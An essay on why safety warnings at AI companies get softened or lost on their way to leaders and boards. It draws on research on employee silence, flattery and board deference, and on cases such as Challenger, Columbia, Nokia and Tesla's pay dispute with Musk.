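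Employees may defer to a leader without feeling afraid. Detert and Edmondson, quoted in Ragan's *5 reasons employees keep their mouths shut*, report that people sometimes stay silent because speaking up seems wrong or out of place. A company could sincerely promise never to punish dissent and still not change the mind of a junior tester who thinks launch dates are none of his business. *'Be a Model, Not a Critic'* draws on the same research to argue that employees typically decide whether to speak based on their own self-protective beliefs rather than their employer's formal systems.

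A researcher who keeps quiet may have learned to do so under a previous boss rather than under the current leader. Glassenberg (2012), in *Exploring Implicit Voice Theories at Work*, used laboratory and field studies to investigate beliefs about speaking up, which he describes as absorbed over time from dealing with authority. None of this research measured how often staff at AI developers withhold safety concerns. The problem may be smaller at a company that hires many researchers straight from universities, where open criticism is part of the job, than at a typical corporation.

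### Getting a result by choosing who decides

A leader can also benefit from other people's guesses about what they want without giving any signal. In three laboratory experiments reported in *Self-Interest through Delegation* (Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber, 2010), some participants repeatedly decided how much money to share with a recipient, while others hired agents to decide for them. Recipients got significantly less when agents decided, and in many cases close to nothing.

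In an experiment by Hamman and colleagues, a principal could end up with nearly all the money without choosing to keep it himself, by hiring an agent who would keep it for him. The researchers suggest that people delegate partly to avoid direct responsibility for selfish or unethical behavior. Similarly, a chief executive who wants quick launches but doesn't want to overrule her safety staff could appoint a head of safety known for approving launches quickly. The new head might approve them sincerely, or might guess why he got the job and approve them to keep it.

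Delegation can also have the opposite result. In *Self-selecting into being a dictator*, Ezquerra Guerra and Kujal (2020) let principals choose whether to divide money themselves or leave it to an agent, and the principals who kept the decision gave less than the agents did. Perhaps the most selfish people preferred to decide themselves, which would make this result compatible with the earlier one. Both experiments show that the choice of who decides can change the outcome, but they involved money rather than a technical judgment about risk. A head of safety has professional standards and a reputation outside the company, and so may be harder to select for obedience than a player in a laboratory game.

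### Useful guesses and wrong ones

No large organization could function if its staff asked the leader about everything. An engineer who knows that the chief executive cares about privacy will leave an intrusive feature out of a proposal without needing a meeting about it. Guessing can also make powerful people more accountable. In Friedrich's example, officials who did not want to consult the public still had to consider what it would tolerate. Many people would say this is how democracy should work, even if they regret what Grey did. At an AI company, a launch team might drop a reckless plan because it expects the safety committee to refuse it. The committee would then have prevented harm without voting, although nobody could prove that it had.

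Guesses about what a leader wants on safety are more dangerous when staff act on them instead of giving the leader evidence they need. The chief executive can later ask for the intrusive feature if the engineer was wrong to leave it out, but she may never learn of an inconclusive result if the weapons tester guesses wrongly about what she would want done with it.

He could easily be wrong. Bachrach and Baratz proposed a "rule of misanticipated reactions" for cases in which someone reluctantly does what he thinks another person wants, then discovers that he misread her or that she would never have punished him for refusing. In the launch story, the chief executive might have cared less about the date than her speech implied. Or she might have cared a great deal and still accepted three more weeks, because she cared even more about not helping someone build a weapon. Staff can infer very little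 from a leader's general enthusiasm about how she would weigh it against a specific danger.

Wrong guesses about what the leader wants tend to last. Staff who never ask for a delay never find out how the leader would respond, so they cannot correct their view. If the request has to pass through several managers, each may guess separately, and the leader's modest preference can become a firm rule by the time it reaches the testers. These managers can also weaken a warning as they pass it up.

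Whether a wrong guess is the leader's fault depends on what she could have known. She can't control everything people infer from a speech. But a chief executive who has spent two years receiving only favorable reviews of a technology with well-known dangers has some reason to ask what her staff are leaving out.

### Deference or agreement

The committee might have approved the Monday launch because its members thought the risk was low. In that case, they would have agreed with the chief executive without deferring to her, but the approval would look the same to an outsider either way.

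Bachrach and Baratz gave the example of an armed sentry who orders a man in uniform to halt, and the man stops. The sentry has exercised power if the man stops because he is afraid of being shot, but not if he is a trained soldier who believes in obeying sentries and would have stopped for an unarmed guard. On this account, power requires a conflict between what two people want, and the one who gives way must do so out of fear of losing something he values more. A committee member who shares the chief executive's view of the risk has no conflict with him, so she has no power over him in this sense.

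Their definition is too narrow for a safety committee, though. It requires the person who complies to have clearly understood what the other wants, but in anticipatory compliance he guesses what that is. It also requires fear, which would exclude Detert and Edmondson's employees who feel that speaking up is out of place. These employees may still withhold a judgment that the company asked them for.

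*Power and Luck* (Lukes and Haglund, 2005) describes a broader test from the political theorist Brian Barry. Barry defines power as the ability to change an outcome from what it would otherwise have been, in the direction a person wants. Someone who gets the result she wants when it would have happened anyway is merely lucky. By this definition, a chief executive whose committee would have approved the launch regardless of her wishes was lucky that its members agreed with her.

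A company can look for deference by observing whether the reviews change when the chief executive's preferences do. In the illustration with *b* and *c* equal, the researcher who privately rated the danger at 8 reported 6 because he thought the chief executive believed it was 4. If he came to think she believed it was 8, he would report 8 without running another test. How much his report changes for a given change in what he thinks she believes shows the weight he puts on her opinion.

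A reviewer who moves his risk estimate toward the leader's may be partly justified, because she might have changed her mind after learning something he doesn't know. It matters whether her knowledge or her wishes have changed. If she has seen a new experiment, he should take her revised opinion seriously. If she wants to move faster because a competitor has just announced a launch, the model is exactly as dangerous as before. The reviewer may reasonably conclude that the company should accept more risk, provided he says so, but if he also lowers his estimate of the danger, he is deferring to her.

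## How warnings weaken on their way to the top

Suppose this time that the weapons tester reports exactly what he found. His test has five groups of questions, and on four of them the new model scores 30%, the same as its predecessor. On the fifth, which covers troubleshooting laboratory work, the score has risen from 20% to 60%. Some of the questions in that group are new, so he can't be sure how much of the rise is real. He writes that the model may have crossed the danger threshold and that he needs three weeks to find out.

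His team leader reports the average for the whole test, which has gone from 28% to 36%. The head of safety calls this a moderate increase, partly due to changes in the questions. A vice president holds the memo for four days because a repeat run is nearly finished and she doesn't want to send up incomplete results. The chief operating officer then asks whether anyone has shown that the model is dangerous. Nobody has, so his briefing doesn't mention the request for three weeks. The chief executive reads that testing has found no evidence of a serious problem and that follow-up work continues.

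Upward distortion is the softening, delay or omission of bad news as it passes from subordinates to superiors. It doesn't require anyone to lie, and all four managers could defend what they did. The team leader hid the one alarming score by averaging it with four ordinary ones. The head of safety described the average accurately. The vice president didn't change the content, but his delay used up four of the six days before launch. The chief operating officer did the most damage, because he changed the burden of proof. He required proof that the model was dangerous, which an inconclusive test can't provide, so the request for more testing looked unnecessary.

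### Four layers of management

If each of four layers passes a concern on at full strength 80% of the time, the chance that it reaches the top intact is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 41%. Each manager could truthfully say she passes on most of what she hears, yet the chief executive would receive fewer than half of the warnings intact. To get 90% of them through, each layer would have to pass on more than 97%. Removing one layer would raise the chance from 41% to only 51%. Keeping all four layers and adding a direct route from the tester to the top, also reliable 80% of the time, would raise the chance that at least one intact copy arrives to 88%.

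This calculation assumes that the managers choose independently. If all four act on the same guess about what the chief executive wants, they will tend to weaken the same warnings. In the extreme case, where either all of them pass a concern on or none does, 80% of concerns arrive intact. That average is better, but the missing 20% would be the concerns everyone expects her to dislike, such as a reason to postpone a launch she has announced. She could have good reason to believe her staff are candid and still miss the most important warnings.

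Laboratory estimates for a single layer are close to the invented 80%, or a little worse. *Upward communication filtering in the project management environment* (Barndt, 1981) compares two studies in which participants played subordinates and independent judges marked which items of information were important. In Boyles and Wicker's study, set in research and development projects, participants passed on 63% of the important items in one experiment and 77% in another. In O'Reilly and Roberts's study, set in a personnel department, they passed on 72% of the important items and 73% of all items, so they kept important information no better than chance. At these rates, between 16% and 35% of the important information would get through four layers. Real managers may do better, since they can repeat a warning and their superiors can ask questions.

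Some filtering is necessary, because a chief executive who received every concern in full would have no time to act on any. Overload can therefore innocently explain many lost warnings, but it can't easily explain a pattern of bad news being lost while good news gets through.

### Ambition, trust and the discomfort of bad news

William Read's 1962 study of managers in large industrial companies tested whether ambition leads people to hide problems from their superiors. He compared how subordinates and their superiors rated the difficulty of the problems the subordinates faced. The more a subordinate wanted promotion, the less the two tended to agree. This suggests that ambitious subordinates were hiding their problems, but the two could also have disagreed because the superior hadn't listened.

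Karlene Roberts and Charles O'Reilly followed this up in 1974 with questionnaires about three possible causes: the subordinate's ambition, his trust in the superior, and the superior's influence over his career. They connected filtering to low trust and, less consistently, to ambition. Barndt found a similar pattern in the wider research, where two later studies concluded that ambition mattered little, whereas every study that measured trust found it strongly associated with open and accurate reporting. The direction of cause is uncertain, because people may come to trust a boss after candid reports have gone well. Still, the results fit poorly with a purely career-based account such as Prendergast's model of yes-men. Even a safety researcher with no interest in promotion may soften a report to a chief executive he doesn't trust.

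People soften bad news even when they have done nothing wrong and are talking to a stranger who has no power over them. In experiments that Sidney Rosen and Abraham Tesser published in 1970, participants took a message asking another person to phone home about very good or very bad news. They usually passed on the request, but were more likely to mention that the news was good than that it was bad. Rosen and Tesser called this reluctance to pass on bad news the mum effect. A manager who reports that follow-up work continues, without saying why, is behaving much like their participants. Some of the softening inside an AI company would therefore happen under any leader, however gentle.

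Hierarchy also discourages people from raising problems. Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin (2003), in *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence*, interviewed 40 people with full-time jobs in industries such as consulting, finance and pharmaceuticals. Thirty-four of them (85%) had at least once felt unable to tell their bosses about an issue they thought important. Only about half generally felt comfortable speaking up. Another 27% could speak only to certain people or about certain issues, most of whom said they could discuss a particular task but not how the organization worked. Of all the interviewees, 35% had kept quiet about problems with the organization's processes or performance, or about ideas for improving them.

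The most common fear, which 30% of the interviewees mentioned, was being labeled a "troublemaker" or "complainer." Others worried about damaging relationships (27.5%), thought speaking up would be futile (25%), feared retaliation (22.5%), or didn't want to hurt someone else (20%). Milliken and colleagues argue that labels matter because they spread. Coworkers stop inviting a supposed troublemaker to discussions, he finds it harder to get help, and his work gets worse, which seems to confirm the label. An employee who foresees this may keep quiet even if he doesn't expect his boss to punish him.

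Of the 34 people who had kept silent, 26 said that colleagues knew about the same issue and were also uncomfortable raising it. So a whole team at an AI company could know about a weakness in its tests while the chief executive, having heard nothing, assumes there is none. The interviews can't show how often this happens, because the participants were part-time business students who volunteered for a study about speaking up, and the interviewers asked them for examples of silence rather than how often they had spoken up.

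*Distinguishing Voice and Silence at Work* (Sherf, Parke and Isaakyan, 2021), which combined earlier studies in a meta-analysis, found only a weak relationship between how much employees spoke up and how much they held back. Speaking up was more closely connected with whether employees thought they had influence, and holding back with whether they felt safe. Someone can offer many suggestions and still conceal what frightens him, so a chief executive who hears lively argument about product features shouldn't conclude that she is hearing everything about risk.

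### When the leader does the talking

The way a leader behaves in a meeting can reduce how much information reaches her. In *When Power Makes Others Speechless*, Tost, Gino and Larrick (2013) gave teams problems that they could solve only by pooling what each member knew. In the first of three experiments, 20 teams of students took part in a simulated climb of Mount Everest. The day before, some of the team leaders wrote a few sentences about a time when they had held power over someone. According to their teammates, these leaders talked about 33% of the time, compared with 19% for leaders who hadn't done the exercise. Their teams also rated them less open to ideas and achieved 59% of their goals, compared with 76% for the other teams.

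Another experiment had 48 teams of three solve a murder mystery with the clues divided among them. One member of each team first wrote about either having power or shopping for groceries, and in half the conditions that person also wore a name tag marked "LEADER." Among teams whose leader wore the tag, 25% identified the murderer if the leader had written about power and 75% if the leader had written about groceries. Without the tag, the topic made no significant difference. Teammates found the people who had written about power somewhat more domineering whether or not they wore the tag, but only those with the tag talked more. Tost and colleagues infer that the other members deferred to the title.

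In the last experiment, 38 teams of four chose among candidates for chief financial officer. None of the teams whose leader had written about power picked the best candidate, compared with 56% of the other teams. The difference disappeared when the instructions reminded the leader that every member had something unique to contribute. If that result is right, an easy change in how a chief executive opens a safety review could affect how much she learns from it.

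There are reasons to be careful with all three results. The last experiment compared only nine teams on each side, and the effects are surprisingly large for a short writing exercise. Harvard also revoked the tenure of one of the researchers, Francesca Gino, in May 2025 after allegations of misconduct in her research, according to GBH News' *In extremely rare move, Harvard revokes tenure and cuts ties* (2025). Gino denies any academic misconduct and says Harvard prevented her from defending herself publicly, as Byrne (2025) reported in *After Losing Tenure, Francesca Gino Maintains Her Innocence*.

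Bazerman, Minson and colleagues explain in *About 'Many Co-Authors'* that Harvard asked for the retraction of four of her papers in 2023. The study of leaders' power wasn't one of them, but her co-authors told Many Co-Authors, a project that documents who handled the data in her published work, that she was involved in collecting the data for all three experiments. An independent replication would be worth more than further analysis of the original results.

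The teams did badly because their leaders took up time in which other members could have shared what they knew. Even if the findings hold up, they don't show the effects of fear, because a student has little to lose by interrupting someone with a name tag.

### Challenger's numbers

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on January 28, 1986, killing its seven astronauts. A rubber O-ring seal in one of its two booster rockets had failed. The physicist Richard Feynman served on the presidential commission that investigated, and wrote an appendix to its report called *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*. He found that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle and its crew ranged from about 1 in 100, from working engineers, to 1 in 100,000, from management. At the managers' figure, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for about 300 years and expected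 to lose one.

Past experience supported the engineers. Of nearly 2,900 earlier flights of solid-fuel rockets, 121 had failed, or about 1 in 24. Feynman thought 1 in 50 was a fairer estimate for mature designs, and that special care might lower the rate below 1 in 100, but not to 1 in 1,000. NASA officials replied that those rockets had carried no people, and that for a crewed vehicle the probability of success was necessarily very close to 1. Feynman wondered whether they meant it was close to 1 or ought to be.

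He also collected separate estimates of the chance that the shuttle's main engines would cause a mission to fail.

| Source of the estimate | Chance of failure per mission |
|---|---|
| Independent engineer advising NASA | 1 or 2 in 100 |
| Engineers at NASA's Marshall center | 1 in 300 |
| Engineers at Rocketdyne, which made the engines | 1 in 10,000 |
| NASA management | 1 in 100,000 |

The estimates don't divide neatly by rank. The managers to whom the Marshall engineers reported gave a figure more than 300 times lower than the engineers' own, as one would expect if warnings weakened on the way up. But the Rocketdyne engineers, who also worked on the engines, were far more optimistic than the Marshall engineers. People whose employer sold the engine or had to defend the program gave lower numbers than the outsider did.

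We also can't tell from the numbers why the managers disagreed with their staff. Feynman suggested that NASA might have wanted to reassure the government to keep its funding, or that the managers might have sincerely believed their figure, in which case they were astonishingly out of touch with their engineers. Only the second explanation is a case of upward distortion, because in the first the managers know the bad news and withhold it from the government.

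On the evening before the Challenger launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, told NASA that the forecast cold might stop the O-rings from sealing. The company recommended against launching below 53°F. Officials at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center challenged the reasoning, and Thiokol's managers conferred privately. One of them told the vice president for engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Thiokol then reversed its recommendation. The vice president later testified that the company had ended up trying, and failing, to prove that the boosters wouldn't work.

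The engineers had spoken plainly, so fear of a leader didn't keep them quiet. Their warning failed further up. First, a vice president gave way to his superior and an important customer. Then the Marshall officials, who considered the matter settled once Thiokol had changed its advice, passed on the new advice without telling the people with final authority over the launch about the original objection.

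In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan offered a different explanation for much of this, which she called the normalization of deviance. Hot gas had damaged O-rings on earlier flights. Each time a shuttle came back safely, engineers and managers together decided that the damage was an acceptable risk, and they built their next decision on that judgment. On her account, nobody had to hide the danger, because most of the people involved had come to see it as normal.

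Feynman found the same kind of drift. Officials noted that gas had eroded one ring by a third of the depth needed to make it fail, and concluded that they had a safety factor of three. Feynman thought any erosion was a warning, because the designers hadn't intended the rings to erode at all. For the main engines, NASA had stopped counting a cracked turbine blade as a failure and counted only a completely broken one. By that definition, no engine had ever failed. Changing the definition removes the warning before anybody has to decide whether to send it upward. A team at an AI company that rewrites its danger threshold whenever a model comes close to it could have the same problem, even if everyone on the team feels free to object.

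### Proving danger at Columbia

A piece of insulating foam hit the left wing of the shuttle Columbia during its launch in January 2003. Sixteen days later the damaged wing failed on the way back to Earth, and all seven astronauts died. While Columbia was in orbit, NASA staff tried three times to get images of the wing from the military, but got none. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board concluded in its 2003 report that engineers had to prove the shuttle was unsafe, when managers should have required proof that it was safe.

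The difference can decide a case even when everyone agrees on the facts. Suppose the engineers put the chance of serious damage at 30%. Managers who insist on a risk below 1% before bringing the crew home would order the pictures, while managers who won't act until the risk exceeds 50% would not. In Columbia's case the rule was also circular, because the engineers had to prove they needed the pictures and could only do so with the pictures themselves. The chief operating officer in the launch story puts the weapons tester in the same position.

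Softer wording also played a part. Engineers presented their analysis of the foam strike on a slide whose title suggested that existing tests gave a cautious estimate of the damage. They noted in small type near the bottom that the foam was far outside the range of those tests. By their figures, it was 640 times the size of the test piece. A busy engineer who is summarizing an uncertain result and expects a skeptical audience might soften the wording this way without being afraid or even noticing.

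One engineer, Rodney Rocha, did hold back because of rank. He drafted an email calling the refusal to seek images wrong and bordering on irresponsible, and showed it to a colleague, but didn't send it up the hierarchy. He later told a television interviewer that he had felt too low in the organization to challenge the manager in charge. His account is direct evidence of silence toward a superior, but it doesn't show that sending the email would have saved the crew. The managers had already heard that engineers wanted pictures. They believed that foam was mainly a maintenance problem, since it had struck shuttles on many earlier flights, and the chair of the mission management team doubted that anyone could do much about damage in orbit. These beliefs were mistaken, but the managers seem to have held them honestly. The board proposed an engineering authority independent of the shuttle program,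 which was meant to counter mistaken confidence as well as silence.

### Fear at Nokia

Nokia's failure in smartphones is better evidence about fear of leaders in particular. For *Distributed Attention and Shared Emotions in the Innovation Process* (2016), Timo Vuori and Quy Huy drew on 76 interviews with Nokia's top managers, middle managers and engineers, and with outside experts. They studied why the world's largest maker of mobile phones fell behind in smartphones between 2005 and 2010, a period that included the iPhone's 2007 launch.

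Vuori and Huy found that top managers, afraid of competitors and shareholders, pressed middle managers for faster results without revealing how serious they thought the threat was. Middle managers were afraid of the top managers, some of whom had a reputation for shouting, and of losing their status or their jobs. They kept quiet about problems or promised more than they could deliver. One recalled urging a colleague to challenge a decision, but the colleague said he didn't have the courage because he had a family with small children.

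As a result, the top managers overestimated Nokia's software. They kept asking for new phones based on Symbian, the company's aging operating system, and invested too little in a replacement. Many of them also lacked the technical background to see that the promises were unrealistic. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, they had formal authority but depended on information they couldn't check, from people who were frightened of them. A founder who understands the technology would be harder to mislead, though her staff might be even less willing to contradict her.

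The interviews rely on memories collected after a disaster. Middle managers who promised too much have a reason to remember their bosses as terrifying, and top managers have a reason to say that nobody warned them. Nokia also had problems that candor alone wouldn't have solved, including hard-to-adapt software and a large range of phones to support. Still, because Vuori and Huy interviewed people at both levels, they could compare what middle managers remembered knowing with what their superiors had believed at the time. The Challenger estimates don't allow that comparison because they show what each group thought but not what anyone held back.

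The top managers made things worse by not talking about their own fears. If middle managers had known how worried their superiors were about Apple, they might have thought the company needed to hear bad news about Symbian. Instead, they saw impatience and responded with optimistic reports, which gave the top managers more reason to expect quick results.

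## Why boards and committees defer to a founder

Directors often go along with a founder they could overrule, and so do the committees they appoint. Directors ought to have less to fear from her than the managers below her do, because the board can dismiss her as chief executive and outside directors usually have careers of their own. Some, however, owe her their seats. Others could oppose her safely but think the company would fail without her.

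### Seats and information

A director who joined the board after the chief executive took office may have got the seat on her recommendation. In *Decoupling Policy from Practice*, Westphal and Zajac (2001) treat the share of such directors as one measure of her power over the board. They reason that a seat brings money and prestige, and people feel obliged to support whoever helped them get it.

Flattery seems to improve a person's chances of getting a board seat. *Set up for a Fall* (Park, Westphal and Stern, 2011) describes earlier studies in which managers and directors who flattered a chief executive were much more likely to get his recommendation for a seat on another board where he served. If companies fill vacancies this way, they will end up with directors who are practiced at agreeing with chief executives.

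American rules now keep chief executives out of the formal nomination process at many listed companies, but they may still influence who is appointed. *CEO power and the strategic selection of accounting financial experts* (Bedford, 2023) found that effective accounting experts were less likely to chair the audit committee when the chief executive was powerful. The experts didn't seem to be avoiding these companies, and the results were consistent with powerful chief executives influencing appointments informally, for example through social ties with the directors who pick the candidates. Anthropic's trust takes the formal choice of most directors away from the founders, but an outsider would also want to know who suggests the candidates.

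Directors depend on the people they supervise for most of what they know about the company. They spend only a limited number of days a year on it, as the Hoover Institution points out in research on where directors turn for advice. In the launch story, they would read the same reassuring summary as the chief executive, or a shorter one.

### What directors make of one another's silence

Directors who have doubts may say nothing because they think their colleagues don't share them. Westphal and Bednar (2005), in *Pluralistic ignorance in corporate boards and firms' strategic persistence*, surveyed outside directors at more than 200 medium-sized American companies. When a company was doing badly, directors tended to underestimate how many of their colleagues shared their concerns about its strategy. This made them less likely to raise the concerns in meetings, and the board less likely to change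 course.

Psychologists use the term pluralistic ignorance for cases in which the members of a group systematically misjudge what the others think. *A century of pluralistic ignorance* (2023) traces the term to the social psychologist Floyd Allport. The Stanford Social Innovation Review gives the example of a Denver charity whose board spent months discussing an illegal needle exchange because one outspoken member wanted it. Most of the others were uncomfortable with breaking the law, but each assumed the rest approved. When one of them objected, several more quickly agreed with her.

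The mistake can come from interpreting other people's silence differently from one's own. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a director is worried about a launch and thinks each colleague has a 50% chance of being worried too. At the meeting, nobody says anything. If he realizes that a worried colleague would speak up only 20% of the time, his estimate should fall only to 44%. If he mistakenly assumes that a worried colleague would speak up 80% of the time, it falls to 17%. On a board with six other directors, he would then expect to have one ally instead of nearly three, and every other worried director may be making the same calculation about him.

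Westphal and Bednar found that the problem was worse when outside directors came from different backgrounds and had few friendships with each other. This is a little surprising, since people often blame boards' silence on directors being too close-knit. A safety committee drawn from medicine, national security and computer science will know more than a committee of three computer scientists, but its members may be worse at guessing what the others think.

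Directors also worry about looking foolish. The economist Nadya Malenko cites a 1989 survey in which 49% of directors felt inhibited about taking a minority position, often because they didn't want to seem incompetent or uninformed to their peers.

### Charisma

The sociologist Max Weber, writing in the early twentieth century, contrasted authority based on law or tradition with authority based on charisma. He defined charisma as a quality that makes people treat someone as extraordinary, with powers that others lack. Charismatic authority depends on followers believing in this quality, and they come to see obedience as a duty. Officials under legal authority obey an office and its rules, while a charismatic leader's staff obey the leader personally and are chosen more for their devotion than their training.

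A safety framework is meant to create legal authority, because it assigns decisions to offices regardless of who holds them. If the company's founder is charismatic, she has charismatic authority as well, and members of a safety committee may feel loyal to her in a way they don't to the committee's charter. Weber thought charismatic authority was unstable because leaders have to keep proving themselves, and they lose their followers if they go too long without success. But a founder whose company has repeatedly done what experts called impossible has already given her directors a lot of proof.

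In experiments published in 2015, Jochen Menges and colleagues found that followers suppressed their emotions in response to charismatic leaders, but not in response to leaders who were considerate to them as individuals. They called this the awestruck effect. The finding is about showing emotion, and a director who hides his unease could still vote against a launch. But an uneasy expression is one of the few signs by which directors might discover that they share a doubt, so awe of the founder would make their silence even harder to interpret.

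### What flattery does to a chief executive

Deference can also change the leader's own judgment. Park and colleagues surveyed chief executives of American companies with sales of more than $100 million, along with executives and directors who dealt with them. Of those executives and directors, 3,135 replied, and the main analysis covers 451 chief executives. Over a year, the average respondent knowingly overpraised a chief executive's strategic insight 3.6 times and overstated their agreement 3.3 times. One manager recalled complimenting a chief executive on getting his company through a rough patch, without mentioning that conditions had been improving across the industry.

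Chief executives who received more flattery overrated themselves more, compared with how their peers rated them, though the correlation was modest (0.24). When their companies did badly, the overconfident ones were slower to change strategy, and the poor results tended to continue. At companies with poor results, an increase of one standard deviation in flattery eventually made the chief executive's dismissal 64% more likely. The results held up for 313 chief executives for whom the researchers could account for earlier overconfidence, which may itself attract flattery.

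Flattered chief executives in the study reported hearing about as much bad news as the others. At Nokia, by contrast, frightened managers kept problems from their superiors. A founder might receive an accurate warning from her safety team and discount it because so many people have told her how good her judgment is. Most of the flatterers in the study worked at other companies, so her own staff could be candid and still fail to persuade her.

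### Expert committees under powerful chief executives

Audit committees are the closest established equivalent to an AI company's board-level safety committee. They oversee a company's accounts and its internal controls, the procedures used to prevent errors and fraud. *CEO Power, Internal Control Quality, and Audit Committee Effectiveness* (Lisic, Neal and colleagues, 2016) studied companies whose audit committees had only independent directors. It combined ten characteristics of each chief executive into an index of power and looked at how often the companies had weaknesses in their controls.

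Lisic and colleagues found that when the chief executive had little power, companies with more financial expertise on the audit committee had fewer weaknesses in their internal controls. This advantage shrank steadily as the chief executive's power increased, and disappeared at high levels. They conclude that a committee with financial expertise can look effective without being effective. The chief executive's involvement in choosing directors didn't explain the result, so a committee chosen without that involvement could have the same problem.

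If safety committees resemble audit committees, adding someone who understands the tests, as the OpenAI Foundation did with Paul Christiano, may make little difference to what the company does when the chief executive is powerful enough. The comparison isn't exact, because accounting has settled standards for what counts as a weakness. Those standards should make it easier for an auditor to insist that one exists, whereas a safety expert often has to argue from incomplete evidence. But powerful chief executives may also run companies that are harder to control for other reasons, and a correlation can't rule that out.

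Board independence doesn't reliably solve the problem either. *Too Unsafe to Monitor?*, a study of how outside directors supervise chief executives, describes the evidence for independent directors and chairs as mixed.

### Policies that nobody carries out

A committee can also approve a good policy without making sure anyone follows it. When an organization adopts a policy on paper but doesn't change its practice, researchers call it decoupling. Westphal and Zajac studied decoupling in share buyback programs at 412 large and medium-sized American companies between 1985 and 1991. Investors liked these programs because they returned spare cash to shareholders, but chief executives had a reason to dislike them because they lost control of that cash. A board could please investors by announcing a program, and the company could then buy back few or no shares.

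Westphal and Zajac measured a chief executive's power over the board in four ways:

- how long he had served compared with the directors
- how many of them had joined after him
- whether he also chaired the board
- how little stock the directors owned

In an average year, companies bought 9% of the shares still available under their programs. After allowing for finances, size and ownership, the rate was only about 0.4 percentage points lower at companies whose chief executive's power was one standard deviation above average.

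A chief executive's power mattered more when the company shared directors with firms that had announced programs and bought nothing. Under a chief executive of average power, these companies had a rate about 2 points lower than companies whose directors had only seen programs carried out in full. Under a chief executive one standard deviation more powerful, the gap was about 3.6 points. Westphal and Zajac infer that leaders learn from other boards that they can adopt a policy without carrying it out, and that powerful leaders are better able to use this lesson.

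In *Symbolic Management of Stockholders*, Westphal and Zajac (1998) studied plans that were supposed to tie executives' pay to long-term results. Over half of the plans never led to a grant of shares. Share prices tended to rise when companies announced such plans, even if the companies never used them, and adopting one made other reforms of the board less likely.

A safety framework could work the same way. If governments and customers give a developer credit for publishing one, a powerful chief executive benefits immediately and can avoid most of the inconvenience of following it by leaving the testing team short of staff or computing power. The directors would have a policy to point to and less reason to ask for anything else.

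The comparison between safety frameworks and share buyback programs is imperfect. A buyback program normally permits a company to buy shares without obliging it to, so a company that buys none breaks no promise and may even be acting sensibly if the price has risen. Safety frameworks contain commitments, and California law now requires large developers to comply with the frameworks they publish. Outsiders can also count repurchased shares much more easily than they can tell whether a committee seriously considered a test result.

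### The fear of losing a superstar

The law professors Assaf Hamdani and Kobi Kastiel offer an explanation based on a chief executive's perceived value to the company, rather than on friendship, fear or votes. In *Superstar CEOs and Corporate Law* (2023), they define superstar chief executives as those whom directors, investors and markets believe make a unique contribution to a company's value. Directors who believe this will worry that dismissing the chief executive would harm the company, and that supervising her too closely might alienate her.

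On this account, replacing the directors with more independent ones wouldn't help much, because the new directors and the shareholders who elected them would probably believe the same thing. The chief executive should also lose her power if people stop believing in her, even if she keeps her title and shares. When OpenAI's directors fired Sam Altman in 2023, they found that much of his power came from employees and investors who wanted him back.

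### Musk and Tesla's directors

The best-documented example is *Tornetta v. Musk*, a case about pay. In 2018 Tesla's board granted Elon Musk options worth up to $55.8 billion if the company met a series of targets. Richard Tornetta, who owned nine shares, sued. Musk had 21.9% of Tesla's votes, not a majority as he has at SpaceX, so the court had to decide whether he had controlled the board's decision some other way.

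Kathaleen McCormick, who heads Delaware's Court of Chancery, ruled in January 2024 that Elon Musk had controlled Tesla's decision on his 2018 pay package. She cited Hamdani and Kastiel's work and reasoned that even independent directors are likely to defer too much to a chief executive they consider uniquely important. The two directors most involved in the pay talks had known Musk for years, and one of them regularly vacationed with his family. Tesla's general counsel, who carried messages between Musk and the directors, had been Musk's divorce lawyer. Another director, Robyn Denholm, had made most of her wealth from serving on Tesla's board.

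Musk proposed the terms and largely set the timetable. He described one change he made to his own proposal as negotiating against himself, and McCormick found little evidence of real bargaining by anyone else. Directors testified that they had seen the process as cooperative, so nobody needed to threaten them.

Musk and the directors denied that he had controlled the decision and argued that the plan was good for shareholders. Shareholders approved it in 2018 and again in June 2024. McCormick found that Tesla had misinformed them before the first vote, including about the directors' independence, and she declined to change her ruling after the second.

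In December 2025 the Delaware Supreme Court gave Musk his options back. It held that canceling the whole grant was the wrong remedy because that left him unpaid for six years of work, and it awarded $1 in nominal damages instead. The court didn't decide whether McCormick, the trial judge, was right about his control of the board, and it neither endorsed nor rejected her detailed findings on how the directors behaved.

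Similar lawsuits will be harder to win because Delaware changed its corporate law in March 2025. Someone with less than a third of the votes now generally can't count as a controlling shareholder, so Musk's 2018 stake would be too small, no matter how much the directors deferred to him.

Tesla's directors still worry about losing Musk. In October 2025 Denholm, by then the board's chair, warned shareholders that he might give up his executive role if they rejected a new pay plan worth up to about $1 trillion. Shareholders approved it with more than 75% of the votes cast.

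### When deferring to a founder makes sense

Directors who defer to a founder may be right. She may have worked on AI for fifteen years, while they have run hospitals or banks. In Aghion and Tirole's model, a poorly informed board does better by accepting an expert's proposal if their interests overlap enough. The founder may also be very hard to replace. Musk's 2018 options would pay out in full only if Tesla's market value grew more than tenfold, to $650 billion, which it did. If the board had driven him away over his pay, shareholders might have lost a fortune.

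The difficulty of replacing a founder is a reason to give in only if she might leave. Suppose losing her would do the company 100 units of harm, and there is a 2% chance she would resign over a three-week delay. The risk of losing her then adds 2 units to the expected harm of the delay. Directors who think of every refusal as a choice between the delay and the founder are acting as if it added 100. McCormick similarly criticized Tesla's board for never asking whether the company needed the plan to keep Musk. He already owned enough shares to gain more than $10 billion from every $50 billion increase in Tesla's value.

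The founder's greater knowledge is a good reason to defer only on the subjects she knows more about. She may be an excellent judge of which research will succeed and still know less than the weapons tester about whether his result is real. Her interests may also differ from those of the people at risk. A founder gains more than almost anyone from a successful launch, while a biological weapon would mostly harm people who own no shares in the company and have no vote on its board.

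There is also some evidence that deference doesn't go to the leaders who most deserve it. In Park and colleagues' survey, the amount of flattery a chief executive received was almost unrelated to how highly peers rated his ability. Lisic and colleagues found that a powerful chief executive weakened the audit committee's expertise more when he was profiting more from insider trading. One would expect the opposite if the committees deferred to leaders who had earned their trust.

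Directors can learn much less from a founder's record about rare disasters than about ordinary business. If she has launched ten models without a catastrophe, they can be fairly confident that she knows how to launch a model. But if each launch had carried a 2% chance of catastrophe, she would still have had about an 82% chance of getting through all ten without one.

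## Theranos and WeWork

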